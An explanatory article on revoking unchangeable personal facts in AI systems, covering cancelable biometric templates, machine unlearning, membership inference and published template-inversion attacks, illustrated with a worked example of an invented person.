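# Revocability in AI systems that learn unchangeable facts about people

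## What does it mean to revoke a fact that cannot change?

A credential, consent or stored record is revocable if someone can withdraw it later so that it stops working. For AI systems that hold facts about people, revocability covers what a person can take back once a system has stored, learned or looked up a fact, and how anyone could check that the withdrawal took effect. The problem is hardest for facts the person cannot change, such as a fingerprint, the geometry of a face, a genome or a date of birth. Two research fields are relevant. Biometric template protection tries to make the stored form of a bodily trait replaceable while the trait stays the same, and machine unlearning tries to remove data from a model after training.

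A person can revoke a leaked password by choosing a new one, but cannot replace a leaked fingerprint. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources department, raised its count of stolen fingerprint records from 1.1 million to 5.6 million, as Fortune (2015) reported. The same attacks exposed social security numbers and other sensitive information of an estimated 21.5 million people. The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) distinguishes between these losses: a person can change a compromised social security number, but after a biometric leak "the individual has no recourse". Scientific American's *What Could Criminals Do with 5.6 Million Fingerprint Files?* describes the harm from the fingerprint theft as more symbolic than practical.

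Biometric characteristics also "do not constitute secrets", according to the digital identity guidelines that NIST, the US standards institute, published in July 2025. Anyone can photograph a face or lift a print from a glass, so NIST accepts biometrics only alongside a physical authenticator, something the person has. Revoking an unchangeable attribute therefore cannot make the fact unknown again. At most it ends some system's ability to use the fact, and systems use facts in different ways.

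### One person in three systems

Hanneke Vos, an invented person, was born on 14 March 1987. Her employer uses face recognition to open its doors and stores a representation of her face. A developer copied forty captioned photographs of her from a running club's website and trained two models on them, one that compares faces and one that answers questions about pictures. Her housing association runs a language model assistant that searches the association's files, including her tenancy file, before it answers.

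The door system begins with a neural network that turns a photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers in which similar inputs get similar numbers. The embedding that the employer keeps for later comparison is Hanneke's biometric template. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) treats "template", "feature vector" and "embedding" as names for the same thing. Several of the networks surveyed in *Biometric Template Protection for Neural-Network-based Face Recognition Systems* (Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel, 2021) produce embeddings of 128 or 512 numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose Hanneke's template is (0.6, 0.8) and this morning's photograph gives (0.8, 0.6). The system multiplies the matching entries and adds the products, which gives 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Because the network scales every embedding to length one, this sum is the cosine of the angle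 between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A stranger whose photograph gives (0.96, −0.28) scores 0.576 − 0.224, or about 0.35. If the operator has set the acceptance threshold at 0.5, the door opens for Hanneke but not for the stranger.

A password system needs no threshold because it stores a one-way hash, a scrambled string that nobody can turn back into the password, and checks for an exact match. But two photographs of Hanneke never give identical embeddings, and even the smallest difference in input produces a completely different hash. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel conclude that comparing hashed faces directly is practically impossible, which is why template protection needs its own transforms.

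The operator chooses the threshold by testing the system on people outside the training data. If the system accepts 100 of a million pairs of photographs of different people, its false match rate is 1 in 10,000. This is the highest rate that NIST permits, and NIST requires systems to meet the limit for every demographic group. If the system also accepts 960 of 1,000 pairs that show the same person, its true match rate is 96%. It then refuses 4% of genuine attempts, just within the 5% limit that NIST recommends. A stricter threshold lowers both the false match rate and the true match rate.

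If Hanneke shows a badge first, the door compares her with one template. Without a badge, it has to search the gallery, the database of all enrolled templates, and each comparison adds a chance of error. When false match rates do not vary between groups, NIST gives the rate of false identifications as the size of the gallery times the false match rate. With 500 employees and a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, that is 0.05, so one stranger in twenty resembles somebody closely enough to get in. At the same threshold, a search of a police gallery of a million faces would return about 100 wrong people. The police would need a false match rate of 1 in 20 million to reduce that to one false identification in twenty searches.

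Each search for somebody else has a 1 in 10,000 chance of returning Hanneke, so over 10,000 searches she can expect to come up once by mistake. The National Academies trace recent false arrests to such errors, and warn that their rate is very high for twins and close relatives. A person in a gallery therefore has a reason to want to be removed even if nobody ever steals the templates.

Hanneke has no entry in the developer's models. Each training example slightly adjusts a very large number of weights, the network's numerical settings, and there is no clean way to find and delete one example's share, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024). She may not even know whether the developer used her photographs. The standard tool for finding out is membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a given record was in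 its training data. In *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026), Gaucher, Linder and colleagues describe a tester who sees a record and the published model or statistic, and has to say whether the record comes from the training data (IN) or is a fresh draw from the same population (OUT).

Their simplest case involves only an average, and it shows why the test can work. Suppose somebody takes 10,000 independent measurements of each of 100 people, scaled so that each measurement has a standard deviation of one, and publishes the 10,000 averages. Each average differs slightly from the population's true value, partly because of the people in the group. The tester, who knows the true values, multiplies Hanneke's deviation on each measurement by the published average's deviation and adds up the products. If Hanneke was not in the group, the products mostly cancel and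 the total is typically within 10 of 0. If she was, her own values helped to shift the averages, and the expected total is 10,000 divided by 100, or 100. Gaucher and colleagues prove that a gap of this kind remains whatever method produced the published figures, provided that there are more measurements than people and the figures are accurate enough.

Tests on trained networks seldom separate the two groups so well, so their error rates in each direction matter. If a test answers IN for 300 of 1,000 photographs that the developer used and for 10 of 1,000 that it did not use, the true positive rate is 30% and the false positive rate is 1%. An auditor who applies this test to 10,000 people, of whom only 100 were in the training data, should expect 30 correct findings and 99 false ones. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) argues for judging such tests at very low false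 positive rates because a test can perform well on average while most of its accusations are wrong. Membership can also be sensitive in itself. Revealing that Hanneke's photographs came from a running club harms nobody, but Gaucher and colleagues recall that the original work concerned medical studies, where membership of one group meant having a rare condition.

When a clerk asks the housing association's assistant which tenants turn forty next year, the system converts the question into an embedding, finds the passages with the closest embeddings, and gives them to the language model, which writes the answer. Hanneke's date of birth is in the file as plain text. It may also be in the index built from the file, in a cached answer, and in whatever memory the assistant keeps between conversations. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes that a fact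 can also survive in the states of connected tools and the logs of past interactions.

### Five senses of revocation

If Hanneke asks all of these organisations to forget her, each can do something and call it revocation. The possible actions fall into five categories.

- Reissue: the employer cancels her stored template and makes a new, different one from the same face. The standards call this renewability.
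- Record deletion: an operator erases the stored data about her, including templates, copies and index entries.
- Influence removal: the developer makes a model behave as if her data had never been in its training set. The yardstick is a retrained reference, a model trained again by the same procedure without those data.
- Output suppression: an operator stops a model from stating a fact about her, whether or not the weights still hold it.
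- Unlinking: the developer alters a recognition model so that it no longer matches two images of her.

Reissue suits a person who wants to keep using the system. If thieves copy the employer's templates, Hanneke can get a new one and still use the door. For this to help her, the protected templates need properties that *Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates* (2025) takes from the standard ISO/IEC 24745. Nobody should be able to reconstruct her face from a template or link her templates across databases, the operator must be able to cancel a template after a breach, and accuracy must not suffer. An employer could meet all these conditions and still keep her enrolment photograph on a backup drive, so reissue can succeed even when record deletion fails.

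Suppose instead that she leaves the job and asks for her records to be deleted. In an opinion piece for the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, the software engineer Naveen Kumar Reddy Pajjuri warns that traces tend to remain in logs, backups, analytics pipelines and trained models after a user clicks "delete". Xu and colleagues distinguish deleting a source record from deleting an index, cache or memory entry, and argue that neither shows that the fact has stopped influencing the system. Even a perfect deletion leaves the recognition network unchanged. Anyone who photographs Hanneke tomorrow and runs the same network gets an embedding close to the erased one, and can match it to any other picture of her. Similarly, if the developer deletes the forty photographs from its disks, it still has the weights it trained on them.

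The developer might therefore go further and retrain both models without her photographs, which is the most literal form of influence removal. The face model will very probably still recognise her. *Damnatio Memoriae* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a model learns from its whole training population what distinguishes one face from another, and applies this to people who were not in the training data. This is also how the employer's door can work for a new recruit. The question-answering model has a similar problem. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who gives a retrained model some public details about a removed person, such as an address and demographics. The model combines them with what it learned from similar people and outputs the person's health status. Nothing in that answer comes from the removed data. So influence removal can be complete while unlinking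 and output suppression both fail.

Output suppression has the opposite weakness. The developer can add a filter that stops the question-answering model from giving Hanneke's date of birth, but the model's weights stay the same. Bogen and colleagues also point out that a filter can catch Spiderman only if someone has given it information about Spiderman. This is more awkward in Hanneke's case, because a simple blocklist would have to contain her name and date of birth, creating a new record of the fact she wanted removed.

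A fact can also remain reachable by several routes. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes forgetting information about a person from forgetting the person, and sorts these routes into four families. A user could ask for Hanneke's date of birth by giving her name or showing her face. They could ask for her name by giving a date of birth or a masked document. They could ask whether two pieces of evidence, such as a face and a fingerprint, belong to the same person. Or they could start from a relative and combine clues until only Hanneke fits. A filter written for the direct question won't necessarily stop the other three.

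Unlinking aims only to prevent recognition. If it works, a surveillance image of Hanneke no longer scores above the threshold against her passport photograph in the model that the developer altered. Another company's model still matches her as before, and her tenancy file is unchanged. Öztürk and colleagues also exclude pairs of frames from the same recording from their goal, because an object tracker can follow a face between frames without recognising anybody.

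Unlinking also conflicts with the other senses. To unlink Hanneke, the developer needs photographs of her. Öztürk and colleagues tune the model on a subset of each person's images, and in their set-up the model had not trained on these people before. The tuning therefore makes its weights depend on their images for the first time. A person who wanted both influence removal and unlinking would be asking the developer to remove the effect of her photographs from the model and also to tune the model on them.

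### Which attributes are at stake

Which senses of revocation are available to Hanneke depends on the kind of fact. Fingerprints, irises and faces identify one person, or nearly so. They are well suited to reissue because matching requires only a close enough comparison, so designers can vary the stored form. "Unchangeable" here means that Hanneke cannot change the trait on request. The trait may still change over time, since faces age, and NIST, which counts typing speed and gait among biometrics, allows systems to update templates as a person changes.

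Many people share a date of birth, sex or nationality. In a city of a million people spread evenly over eighty years of age, about 34 have any given date of birth. Adding sex leaves about 17, and adding a district with a twentieth of the population leaves roughly one, so the combination can identify Hanneke even though no single fact does. Nationality can change by naturalisation, and some countries let people change their recorded sex, though the earlier entry remains a fact about the past. Reissuing any of these facts makes no sense, because a different date of birth, for example, would be false.

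The two kinds of fact also overlap. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel report that the features a network extracts from a face can reveal gender, race and age, so Hanneke's template can give a fair idea of her age even if her employer never asked for it. The law can still treat the two kinds very differently. The Illinois General Assembly defined biometric identifiers as retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of hand or face geometry, and excluded photographs, demographic data and physical descriptions such as height or eye colour. That definition covers a scan of Hanneke's face geometry but not the birthday in her tenancy file.

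Illinois left biological materials to a separate genetic privacy statute, and genetic data do differ from both other kinds. Hanneke's genome identifies her as surely as a fingerprint does, unless she has an identical twin, but she also shares parts of it with relatives, including about half with a full brother. If both have sent samples to the same company and she has hers erased, the company keeps his and whatever it implies about her, and he has no obligation to withdraw it.

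## How can a fingerprint or a face be reissued like a password?

Reissuable biometrics began as an attempt to copy the way banks handle stolen card numbers. In their IBM patent *System and method for distorting a biometric for transactions with enhanced security*, Bolle, Connell and Ratha point out that a bank can cancel a compromised number and assign another. A customer whose fingerprint is stolen can only switch to one of nine other fingers, and a customer whose face data is stolen has no other face to use. The same finger may also open the customer's office, computer and bank account, so one leak can compromise all of them.

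*Enhancing security and privacy in biometrics-based authentication systems* (Ratha, Connell and Bolle, 2001) proposed cancelable biometrics as a solution. The system uses a key to distort the trait, stores only the distorted version, and distorts every later sample with the same key before comparing the two. After a leak, the operator discards the stored version and enrolls the same finger again with a new key.

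The distortion has to be repeatable, so that two samples of one trait come out nearly alike, and non-invertible, so that nobody can recover the original. Bolle and colleagues describe warping the image of a face, scrambling a voice recording in time and moving the points that software uses to compare fingerprints. File compression is unsuitable because the method is public and decompression almost restores the original picture. Rathgeb and Uhl explain in *A survey on biometric cryptosystems and cancelable biometrics* (2011) that conventional encryption is unsuitable because the system has to decrypt the template to compare it, which exposes it at every login. According to IBM Research's slides *Performance evaluation of cancelable biometrics* (2010), each account can have its own distortion, and existing matching software still works because the format stays the same.

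### Random projection and BioHashing

Suppose Hanneke's face gives the embedding (3, 1, −2), unscaled to keep the arithmetic simple. Key A consists of two rows of numbers, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The system combines the embedding with each row, using the same multiply-and-add step that compared two embeddings at the door. The first row gives 3 + 0 − 2 = 1 and the second gives 0 + 1 − 2 = −1. The system writes 1 for a positive result and 0 otherwise, so Hanneke's protected template under key A is 1,0. The next morning a slightly different photograph gives (2.8, 1.2, −2.1). The results are 0.7 and −0.9, so the bits are again 1,0 and the door opens.

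If thieves copy the template, the employer can switch to key B, with rows (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, −1). The first photograph gives 4 and 4, and the second gives 4 and 3.7, so both produce the bits 1,1. A thief who feeds the stolen 1,0 into the system now has the second bit wrong.

With only two bits, about a quarter of all strangers would match by chance, so a working system computes many more. Some of the sums then lie close to zero, where noise can flip the bit. BioHashing, a widely studied scheme of this kind, therefore counts the positions in which two bit strings differ, known as the Hamming distance, and accepts a small number. *Cancelable Face Biometrics With Soft-Biometric Privacy Enhancement* (Melzi, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2025) describes BioHashing as giving each person their own random matrix with rows at right angles to one another, as in key B but not key A. The operator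 stores the bits. The random data used to generate the matrix is the secret, which the person can carry on a token. A reissue replaces both the bits and the random data.

Someone who steals the bits 1,0 and key A learns that the first and third numbers of Hanneke's embedding have a positive sum and that the second and third do not. Her embedding meets both conditions, but so do (5, 0, −1) and infinitely many others. Each further bit adds another such condition, so a longer template tells people apart better but also narrows down what the face can be.

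### PolyProtect

Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel (2021), in *Towards Protecting Face Embeddings in Mobile Face Verification Scenarios*, transform the embedding with polynomials instead. Their scheme, PolyProtect, gives each enrolled person a list of whole-number coefficients and a list of exponents. The system takes the first five numbers of the embedding, raises each to its own exponent, multiplies it by its own coefficient and adds the results:

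p₁ = c₁v₁^e₁ + c₂v₂^e₂ + c₃v₃^e₃ + c₄v₄^e₄ + c₅v₅^e₅

It then moves along the embedding and repeats the calculation to get p₂, p₃ and so on.

For example, suppose the system splits the embedding (0.6, −0.5, 0.2, 0.4) into groups of two and uses coefficients (3, −2) and exponents (2, 1). The two values of the protected template are then 3 × 0.36 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.08 and 3 × 0.04 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.68. If the operator reissues the template with coefficients (−1, 4) and exponents (1, 2), the same face gives (0.4, 0.44). The operator stores the protected template and has to keep the coefficients and exponents secret. After a leak, it replaces the template, coefficients and exponents. The system compares protected templates by cosine similarity, just as it compares ordinary embeddings.

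A thief who has the first template and its keys faces two equations with four unknowns, which many embeddings solve. The designers can weaken this protection by letting neighbouring groups overlap. With an overlap of one, the middle pair (−0.5, 0.2) contributes a third number, 0.35, and so a third equation. For an embedding of 128 numbers and groups of five, the protected template has 26 numbers without overlap and 124 with the largest overlap. More overlap preserves more information about the face, which improves matching but makes inversion easier. *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect* (Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel, 2026) found that inversion was easier than the original tests had suggested, but harder again when the keys were chosen carefully.

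### Fuzzy commitment and fuzzy extractors

Two photographs of the same face produce different hashes. Fuzzy commitment, which Juels and Wattenberg introduced in 1999, avoids this problem by hashing a random secret and using the face only to recover it. Rathgeb and Uhl describe the procedure, which a six-bit example can illustrate.

Suppose the system reduces Hanneke's face to the bits 101100 and draws the random secret 1,0. It writes each secret bit three times to get the codeword 111000, then marks each position where the face and the codeword differ with a 1, which gives 010100. The operator stores this difference string and a hash of the codeword, and deletes the face bits and the codeword. Her next photograph gives 101110, with one bit wrong. The system flips the marked positions to get 111010, and a majority vote within each group of three restores 111000. Its hash matches the stored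 one, so the door opens. A stranger with the bits 010111 would produce the codeword 000111, whose hash doesn't match.

The codeword is secret, and nobody stores it. To reissue it, the operator draws a new secret, say 0,1, which gives the codeword 000111, the difference string 101011 and a new hash. Calculating the difference string requires Hanneke's face bits, which the operator threw away, so she has to come back to the camera. Rathgeb and Uhl note that updating the key usually requires such a re-enrolment. The same applies to any scheme that stores only a one-way distortion.

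This miniature version offers little protection. It has only four codewords, so a thief who has the difference string knows that Hanneke's face bits are one of four strings and can test each against the hash. Protection depends on a huge number of codewords and a trait that is hard to guess. One iris system in Rathgeb and Uhl's survey bound 140-bit keys to iris readings of 2,048 bits. Its developers tested it on 700 images from 70 people.

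A fuzzy extractor derives a random-looking string from the trait and stores helper data that reproduce the same string from a later sample. The helper data play the role that the difference string plays in fuzzy commitment. A secure sketch uses such data to recover the original reading. *Secure Biometrics* (2013) reports that fuzzy commitment and secure sketches offer information-theoretic guarantees, which hold however much computing power an attacker has. On revocation, the operator makes new helper data and a new string. A scheme that derives its key from the trait without helper data cannot do this, because the same finger would give the same key again.

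Some later systems train a neural network to turn each person's face into a code assigned in advance, and store only the code's hash. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2024) object in *BioDeepHash* that replacing one person's code means retraining the whole network, which requires the operator to keep unprotected photographs. The operator would therefore have to refuse requests to delete those photographs in order to keep reissuing codes. Their network instead learns a stable code for each person, which the system combines with a replaceable string before hashing. A reissue changes only the string and the hash, and the string does not need to be secret.

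### Matching under encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a toy version, the secret number is 101. To encrypt a whole number, add any multiple of 101, and to decrypt, divide by 101 and keep the remainder. Hanneke's template from the door example, (0.6, 0.8), becomes (6, 8) in whole numbers and might encrypt to (511, 311). The morning photograph, (8, 6), might encrypt to (210, 410). A server without the secret number can still compute 511 × 210 + 311 × 410 = 234,820. The key holder divides this by 101 and gets the remainder 96, which is 100 times the score of 0.96 that the door calculated from the unencrypted numbers. An expert could break this toy version quickly. Real schemes are far more elaborate, but in them too the server calculates with encrypted numbers and the key holder decrypts the result.

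Encryption does not change the score, so in theory accuracy should not suffer. In their survey of face protection, Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel name the amount of computation required as the long-standing obstacle and the decryption key as the greatest weakness. The operator stores the encrypted template and has to keep the key secret, because anyone who obtains it can recover the original embedding in full.

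If the operator suspects a leak, it can generate a new key and re-encrypt the whole gallery without photographing anyone again, because it can still decrypt the old entries. But a thief who copied the old ciphertexts could also decrypt them with the old key, so changing the key protects Hanneke only if the thief never gets the old one.

### What ISO/IEC 24745 requires

The international standard for all these schemes is ISO/IEC 24745, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022). It lists renewability and revocability as security requirements, alongside confidentiality, integrity and availability. It lists irreversibility and unlinkability as privacy requirements, and the 2022 edition is more explicit in requiring these two than the first edition of 2011. Researchers add accuracy, so a scheme should have four properties: the operator can reissue a template (renewability),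 nobody can reconstruct the trait from it (irreversibility), nobody can connect it to the person's other templates (unlinkability), and recognition does not suffer (accuracy).

*General Framework to Evaluate Unlinkability in Biometric Template Protection Systems* (Gomez-Barrero, Galbally and colleagues, 2023) quotes the standard's wording on irreversibility, which rules out determining "any information" about the original. Rathgeb and Uhl give a weaker version, that reconstructing the original template should be computationally hard. Hanneke's bits 1,0 might pass the weaker test, but they fail the stricter one because anyone with key A learns something from them about two of her sums. The difference matters in practice. Melzi and colleagues warn that when thieves have the keys and can partly reverse the templates, cancelable schemes cannot stop them from estimating sex, age or ethnicity.

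The four properties are only useful together. If an employer stored random numbers as templates, nobody could invert or link them, but the door system could not recognise anyone. If the employer reissued a template by flipping every bit, from 1,0 to 0,1, the template would be new, but anyone could tell which old one it replaced. Yet developers have seldom tested renewability or unlinkability. Of the 40 entries in Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel's overview of face protection methods, I count only eight with an experiment on either.

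### How linkable are two templates?

Gomez-Barrero and colleagues turned unlinkability into a number. Suppose that a thief has the protected galleries of two organisations, each made with different keys, and a method that gives any pair of templates a similarity score s. The researchers record how often each score occurs when the two templates come from the same person's trait and how often when they come from different people. Dividing the first frequency by the second gives the likelihood ratio LR(s). The prior ratio ω is the odds, before anyone looks at the score, that a pair comes from the same person. The linkability of a score is then:

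D(s) = (LR(s) × ω − 1) / (LR(s) × ω + 1) if LR(s) × ω is greater than 1, and D(s) = 0 otherwise

This is the probability that the two templates come from the same person minus the probability that they do not, with negative values set to zero. For a whole system, D_sys is the average of D(s) over the scores that same-person pairs produce. It ranges from 0, where the scores give no help in telling same-person pairs from different-person pairs, to 1, where they separate the two completely. In the following invented example, ω is 1.

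| Score | Same-person pairs | Different-person pairs | LR(s) | D(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 0 |
| Medium | 50% | 60% | 0.83 | 0 |
| High | 30% | 10% | 3 | 0.5 |

Only high scores help the thief. They make up 30% of same-person pairs, so D_sys is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

Gomez-Barrero and colleagues recommend setting ω to 1 when the true odds are unknown. This is the worst case, and it assumes that the thief is choosing between two people. If the second gallery holds 500 people, ω is 1/499. A high score then raises the odds from 1/499 to 3/499, and D(s) falls to 0. But if the thief already knows that Hanneke is one of two tenants at an address, ω is 1 again.

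The measure also depends on how the thief compares templates. A value near 0 means that the tested method fails to link them, but a better one might succeed. The protocol requires more than five galleries with different keys, which guards against a lucky choice of keys but not against a better comparison method.

### A test with field data from Ethiopia and Ghana

Aid agencies want to be able to reissue biometric templates because a lost device can expose the people recorded on it. When the Taliban took over Afghanistan, they obtained biometric devices that the US Army had left behind and used them to identify people who had had ties to the army. *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems* (Stragapede, Merrick and colleagues, 2025) cites this case in describing a system designed by Simprints, the Swiss research institute Idiap and the International Committee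 of the Red Cross. The system has to run on cheap phones without an internet connection, and the operator must be able to revoke and reissue templates when a phone goes missing. The team assumed that a thief would get everything on the phone, including the keys, which ruled out homomorphic encryption. Homomorphic encryption was also too slow, so the team chose PolyProtect.

They tested it on two photographs each of 942 people in Ethiopia and two fingerprints each of 119 people in Ghana. The images came from field projects, but the test was not a live roll-out. They used groups of seven numbers. The table gives the face results at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the same rate as for Hanneke's door. In the stolen-key column, impostors apply the victim's keys to their own faces. The last column gives the share of protected templates from which the team, using the keys, rebuilt an embedding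 good enough to match.

| Overlap | True match rate, keys secret | True match rate, keys stolen | Templates inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 94.27% | n/a | n/a |
| 0 | 93.40% | 87.54% | 0% |
| 4 | 95.65% | 91.95% | 0% |
| 5 | 95.97% | 93.36% | 0.83% |
| 6 | 96.39% | 94.20% | 98.20% |

The most accurate setting protects almost nobody once the keys are stolen. An overlap of 4 looks like a reasonable compromise, though it performs about two percentage points worse in that case.

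A protected system scores better while the keys stay secret because each person's key helps to tell them apart. Without protection, the fingerprint network had an equal error rate of 40.21%, meaning that when its threshold was set to make the two error rates equal, it wrongly accepted about 40% of impostors and wrongly rejected about 40% of genuine users. Guessing would give 50%. The rate fell to 7.13% with secret keys but returned to 40.83% with stolen keys, so the system was mostly recognising the key. An accuracy figure for a protected system is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the keys were secret or stolen.

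Searching a gallery is harder because the system does not know whose key to apply and has to try every enrolled person's key. The right person came first in 98.09% of face searches without protection and in 96.47% with protection at an overlap of 4.

The linkability test used ten protected templates per person, made with different keys. For faces, the linkability score D_sys fell from 0.757 without protection to between 0.077 and 0.078 with random keys. Rejecting keys that produced similar templates lowered it slightly further. Unprotected fingerprints scored only 0.277 because the network matched them poorly.

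Few operators use biometric template protection. In January 2026, Biometric Update's *Researchers warn biometric template protection still not adopted by industry* reported on a new handbook whose editors blame a lack of incentives, a preference for traditional encryption and doubts about how robust the newer methods are. Norway may become an exception, as its banks are testing homomorphic encryption.

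### What a reissue cancels

A reissue revokes a token only at the places that refuse the old token or the old key. Once Hanneke's employer has moved its doors to key B, a stolen 1,0 is useless there. If a branch office has its own copy of the gallery and still runs key A, the stolen token still works at the branch. The operator therefore has to find every copy of the gallery. It can also make theft harder by splitting the token, since ISO/IEC allows the data needed to recompute a template to be stored apart from the data the system compares. If the key is on Hanneke's badge, the employer can cancel the badge as well.

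A missing field phone is the harder case. The agency can issue new keys to all its other phones, but the missing one still holds the old templates and keys, and it can identify people without a connection. Whoever has it can go on recognising everybody enrolled on it. A thief who takes Hanneke's 1,0 and key A can likewise go on recognising her, because her next photograph, (2.8, 1.2, −2.1), still gives 1,0 under key A, whatever the employer has done since.

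Reissue also assumes that only the protected template leaked. If thieves got the embedding (3, 1, −2) itself, for example from an old backup, they can compute 1,1 as soon as they learn key B, and the same is true for every later key.

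## When does a reissued template fail to protect the person?

A thief can get an unprotected embedding of Hanneke's face without breaking into the employer's systems, by feeding one of the running club's public photographs of her into the network that the door uses. Developers publish many recognition networks for anyone to download.

Reissuing a template can therefore undo only the exposure that the theft added to what was already public. For Hanneke that may be little, but a theft can expose more about other people. Suppose a women's shelter uses the same kind of door and stores embeddings without names. Thieves who copy its gallery have no photographs to start from, so the residents' safety depends on whether anyone can turn the stored numbers back into faces.

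### Turning an embedding back into a face

In template inversion, an attacker reconstructs a picture of a face from its embedding. The attacker collects photographs of other people, runs each one through the recognition network, and trains a second network to turn the embeddings back into pictures. In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026), the attacker needs one leaked embedding and must be able to run photographs through the recognition network, but doesn't need to know its weights. The training photographs can even be synthetic.

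*Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) lists seven earlier attacks in which the rebuilt face passed as the real person in 94% to 98% of cases, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. An eighth attack, which its developers tested at the 1 in 10,000 rate that Hanneke's door uses, succeeded in 73% of cases. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena, 2025) reports inverting at least 99.9% of the unprotected embeddings tested, at a looser threshold.

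Kim and colleagues' attack needs no leaked embedding. Amazon's Rekognition service compares two pictures and returns a confidence score from 0 to 100. The team compared 100 varied faces with an enrolled person's face and used the scores to estimate that face's embedding. A free network could stand in for Amazon's because well-trained networks arrange faces in similar ways. For 92.8% of the people in a standard test set, the face rebuilt from this estimate scored at least 99, the threshold that Amazon recommends for law enforcement. An earlier method achieved this for 0.33% with the same number of comparisons. The rebuilt faces do not look much like the targets to people. The team sent image files straight to the service, so the result does not cover a printed face held up to a camera.

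The shelter should therefore treat a gallery of unprotected embeddings as if it held photographs. Protected templates are meant to be safer, but whether they are depends on how many leak and whether the keys leak too.

### Old templates and keys add up

Suppose thieves have copied both of Hanneke's templates from the earlier example, along with both keys. Under key A, template 1,0 gives two conditions that leave one sixth of the directions in which her embedding could point. Under key B, template 1,1 adds the condition that the first and second numbers have a positive sum, which leaves one twelfth. This rules out (1, −3, 0), for example, which fitted the first template. The last bit happens to follow from the other three, so it adds nothing.

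A real embedding has hundreds of numbers, so a single leaked template leaves many possible values for them. But the face stays the same when a template is reissued, so each template that leaks with its key narrows down the same numbers further. Researchers call combining these leaks an attack via record multiplicity. According to *Interpretable security analysis of cancellable biometrics using constrained-optimized similarity-based attack* (2020), thieves can use it to match a person's records across databases or to generate a template.

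A thief does not need the true embedding just to open the door. *Secure Biometrics* points out that a thief who has the key can use any input whose transformed version is close to the stored template. The invented embedding (5, −4, 3) scores only 0.19 against Hanneke's (3, 1, −2), so an unprotected door would reject it. But it gives 1,0 under key A and 1,1 under key B, so it would open the door both before and after the reissue.

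A reissued template fails to protect the person when an attacker can use the stolen template and its key to compute a fake input that also matches the new template. In *A Cryptanalysis of Two Cancelable Biometric Schemes based on Index-of-Max Hashing*, Atighehchi, Ghammam and colleagues (2019) tested this attack on a scheme that its designers had described as resistant to it. They used five fingerprint readings from each of 100 people. Each protected template had 300 entries, and each entry recorded which of 16 random sums was largest. From one stolen template and its key, the team computed a fake input in seconds. They then applied the person's next key to the fake and compared the result with the person's next template, which they had not used to make the fake. On average, 44.6% of the entries agreed. Chance would give about 6%, and the designers had set the acceptance threshold at 1% or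 6%. With four stolen templates and keys, average agreement rose to 56%, and the lowest agreement for any of the 100 people rose from 17.7% to 38%. The team could also tell whether two templates came from the same person in 97% of cases.

In this test, reissuing the template did not revoke anything if the thieves also learned the new key. This is another reason to keep keys on badges, separate from the gallery.

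Some schemes fail completely after two leaks. Prabhakar and colleagues built a fuzzy extractor that hides an embedding of 180 numbers behind a random secret of 60 numbers. The helper data amount to 180 equations. Eliminating the secret leaves 120 equations, too few to solve for the 180 unknown numbers. Leaked helper data from a second enrolment add another 120, which is enough. The team recovered all 1,000 test embeddings exactly. They enrolled each photograph twice, as an operator does when it reissues templates from stored pictures. A new photograph would shift the embedding slightly, so the two sets of equations would no longer agree exactly.

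### PolyProtect under a stronger attack

Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues asked how much thieves could recover from a single PolyProtect template and its keys. When the embedding's 512 numbers are split into groups of five with no overlap, the thieves have only 103 equations for those 512 unknowns. But they only need an embedding close enough to match. They can start with a guess that resembles a typical face embedding and use a standard numerical solver to adjust it until its protected version resembles the stolen template.

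The designers' original tests measured that resemblance by straight-line distance, which depends on both the direction and the length of a list of numbers. The 2026 tests used the angle instead, because the recognition system ignores length. The team attacked one template from each of 604 people in three sets of photographs, with ten starting guesses per template. They drew the guesses from the statistics of the embeddings under attack, which gave them more information than a real thief would have.

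The team's remedy is to attack each template before using it. The system draws random keys, tries to invert the resulting template, and draws new keys if the inversion succeeds. The table compares random keys with keys selected this way for one recognition network, at an overlap of 3 and a false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Photographs | Inverted, random keys | Inverted, selected keys | Genuine users refused, random keys | Genuine users refused, selected keys |
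|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled setting, 337 people | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| Mobile phones, 70 people | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Inside a car, infrared, 197 people | 98.6% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 10.4% |

Without overlap, random keys still left between 15% and 75% of templates open to inversion. Selecting keys removes most of this vulnerability, but the system then refuses more genuine users, including one in ten in the car. At an overlap of 3 and the strictest setting, the system also discarded an average of more than 400 keys per person and took 25 to 30 minutes to find a good one.

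A selected key has passed a test against only one solver. Changing the distance measure overturned the earlier results, and Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues describe their attacker only as the strongest found so far. The field test in Ethiopia and Ghana used groups of seven, so the new figures do not contradict it, but somebody should repeat it with the angle-based solver.

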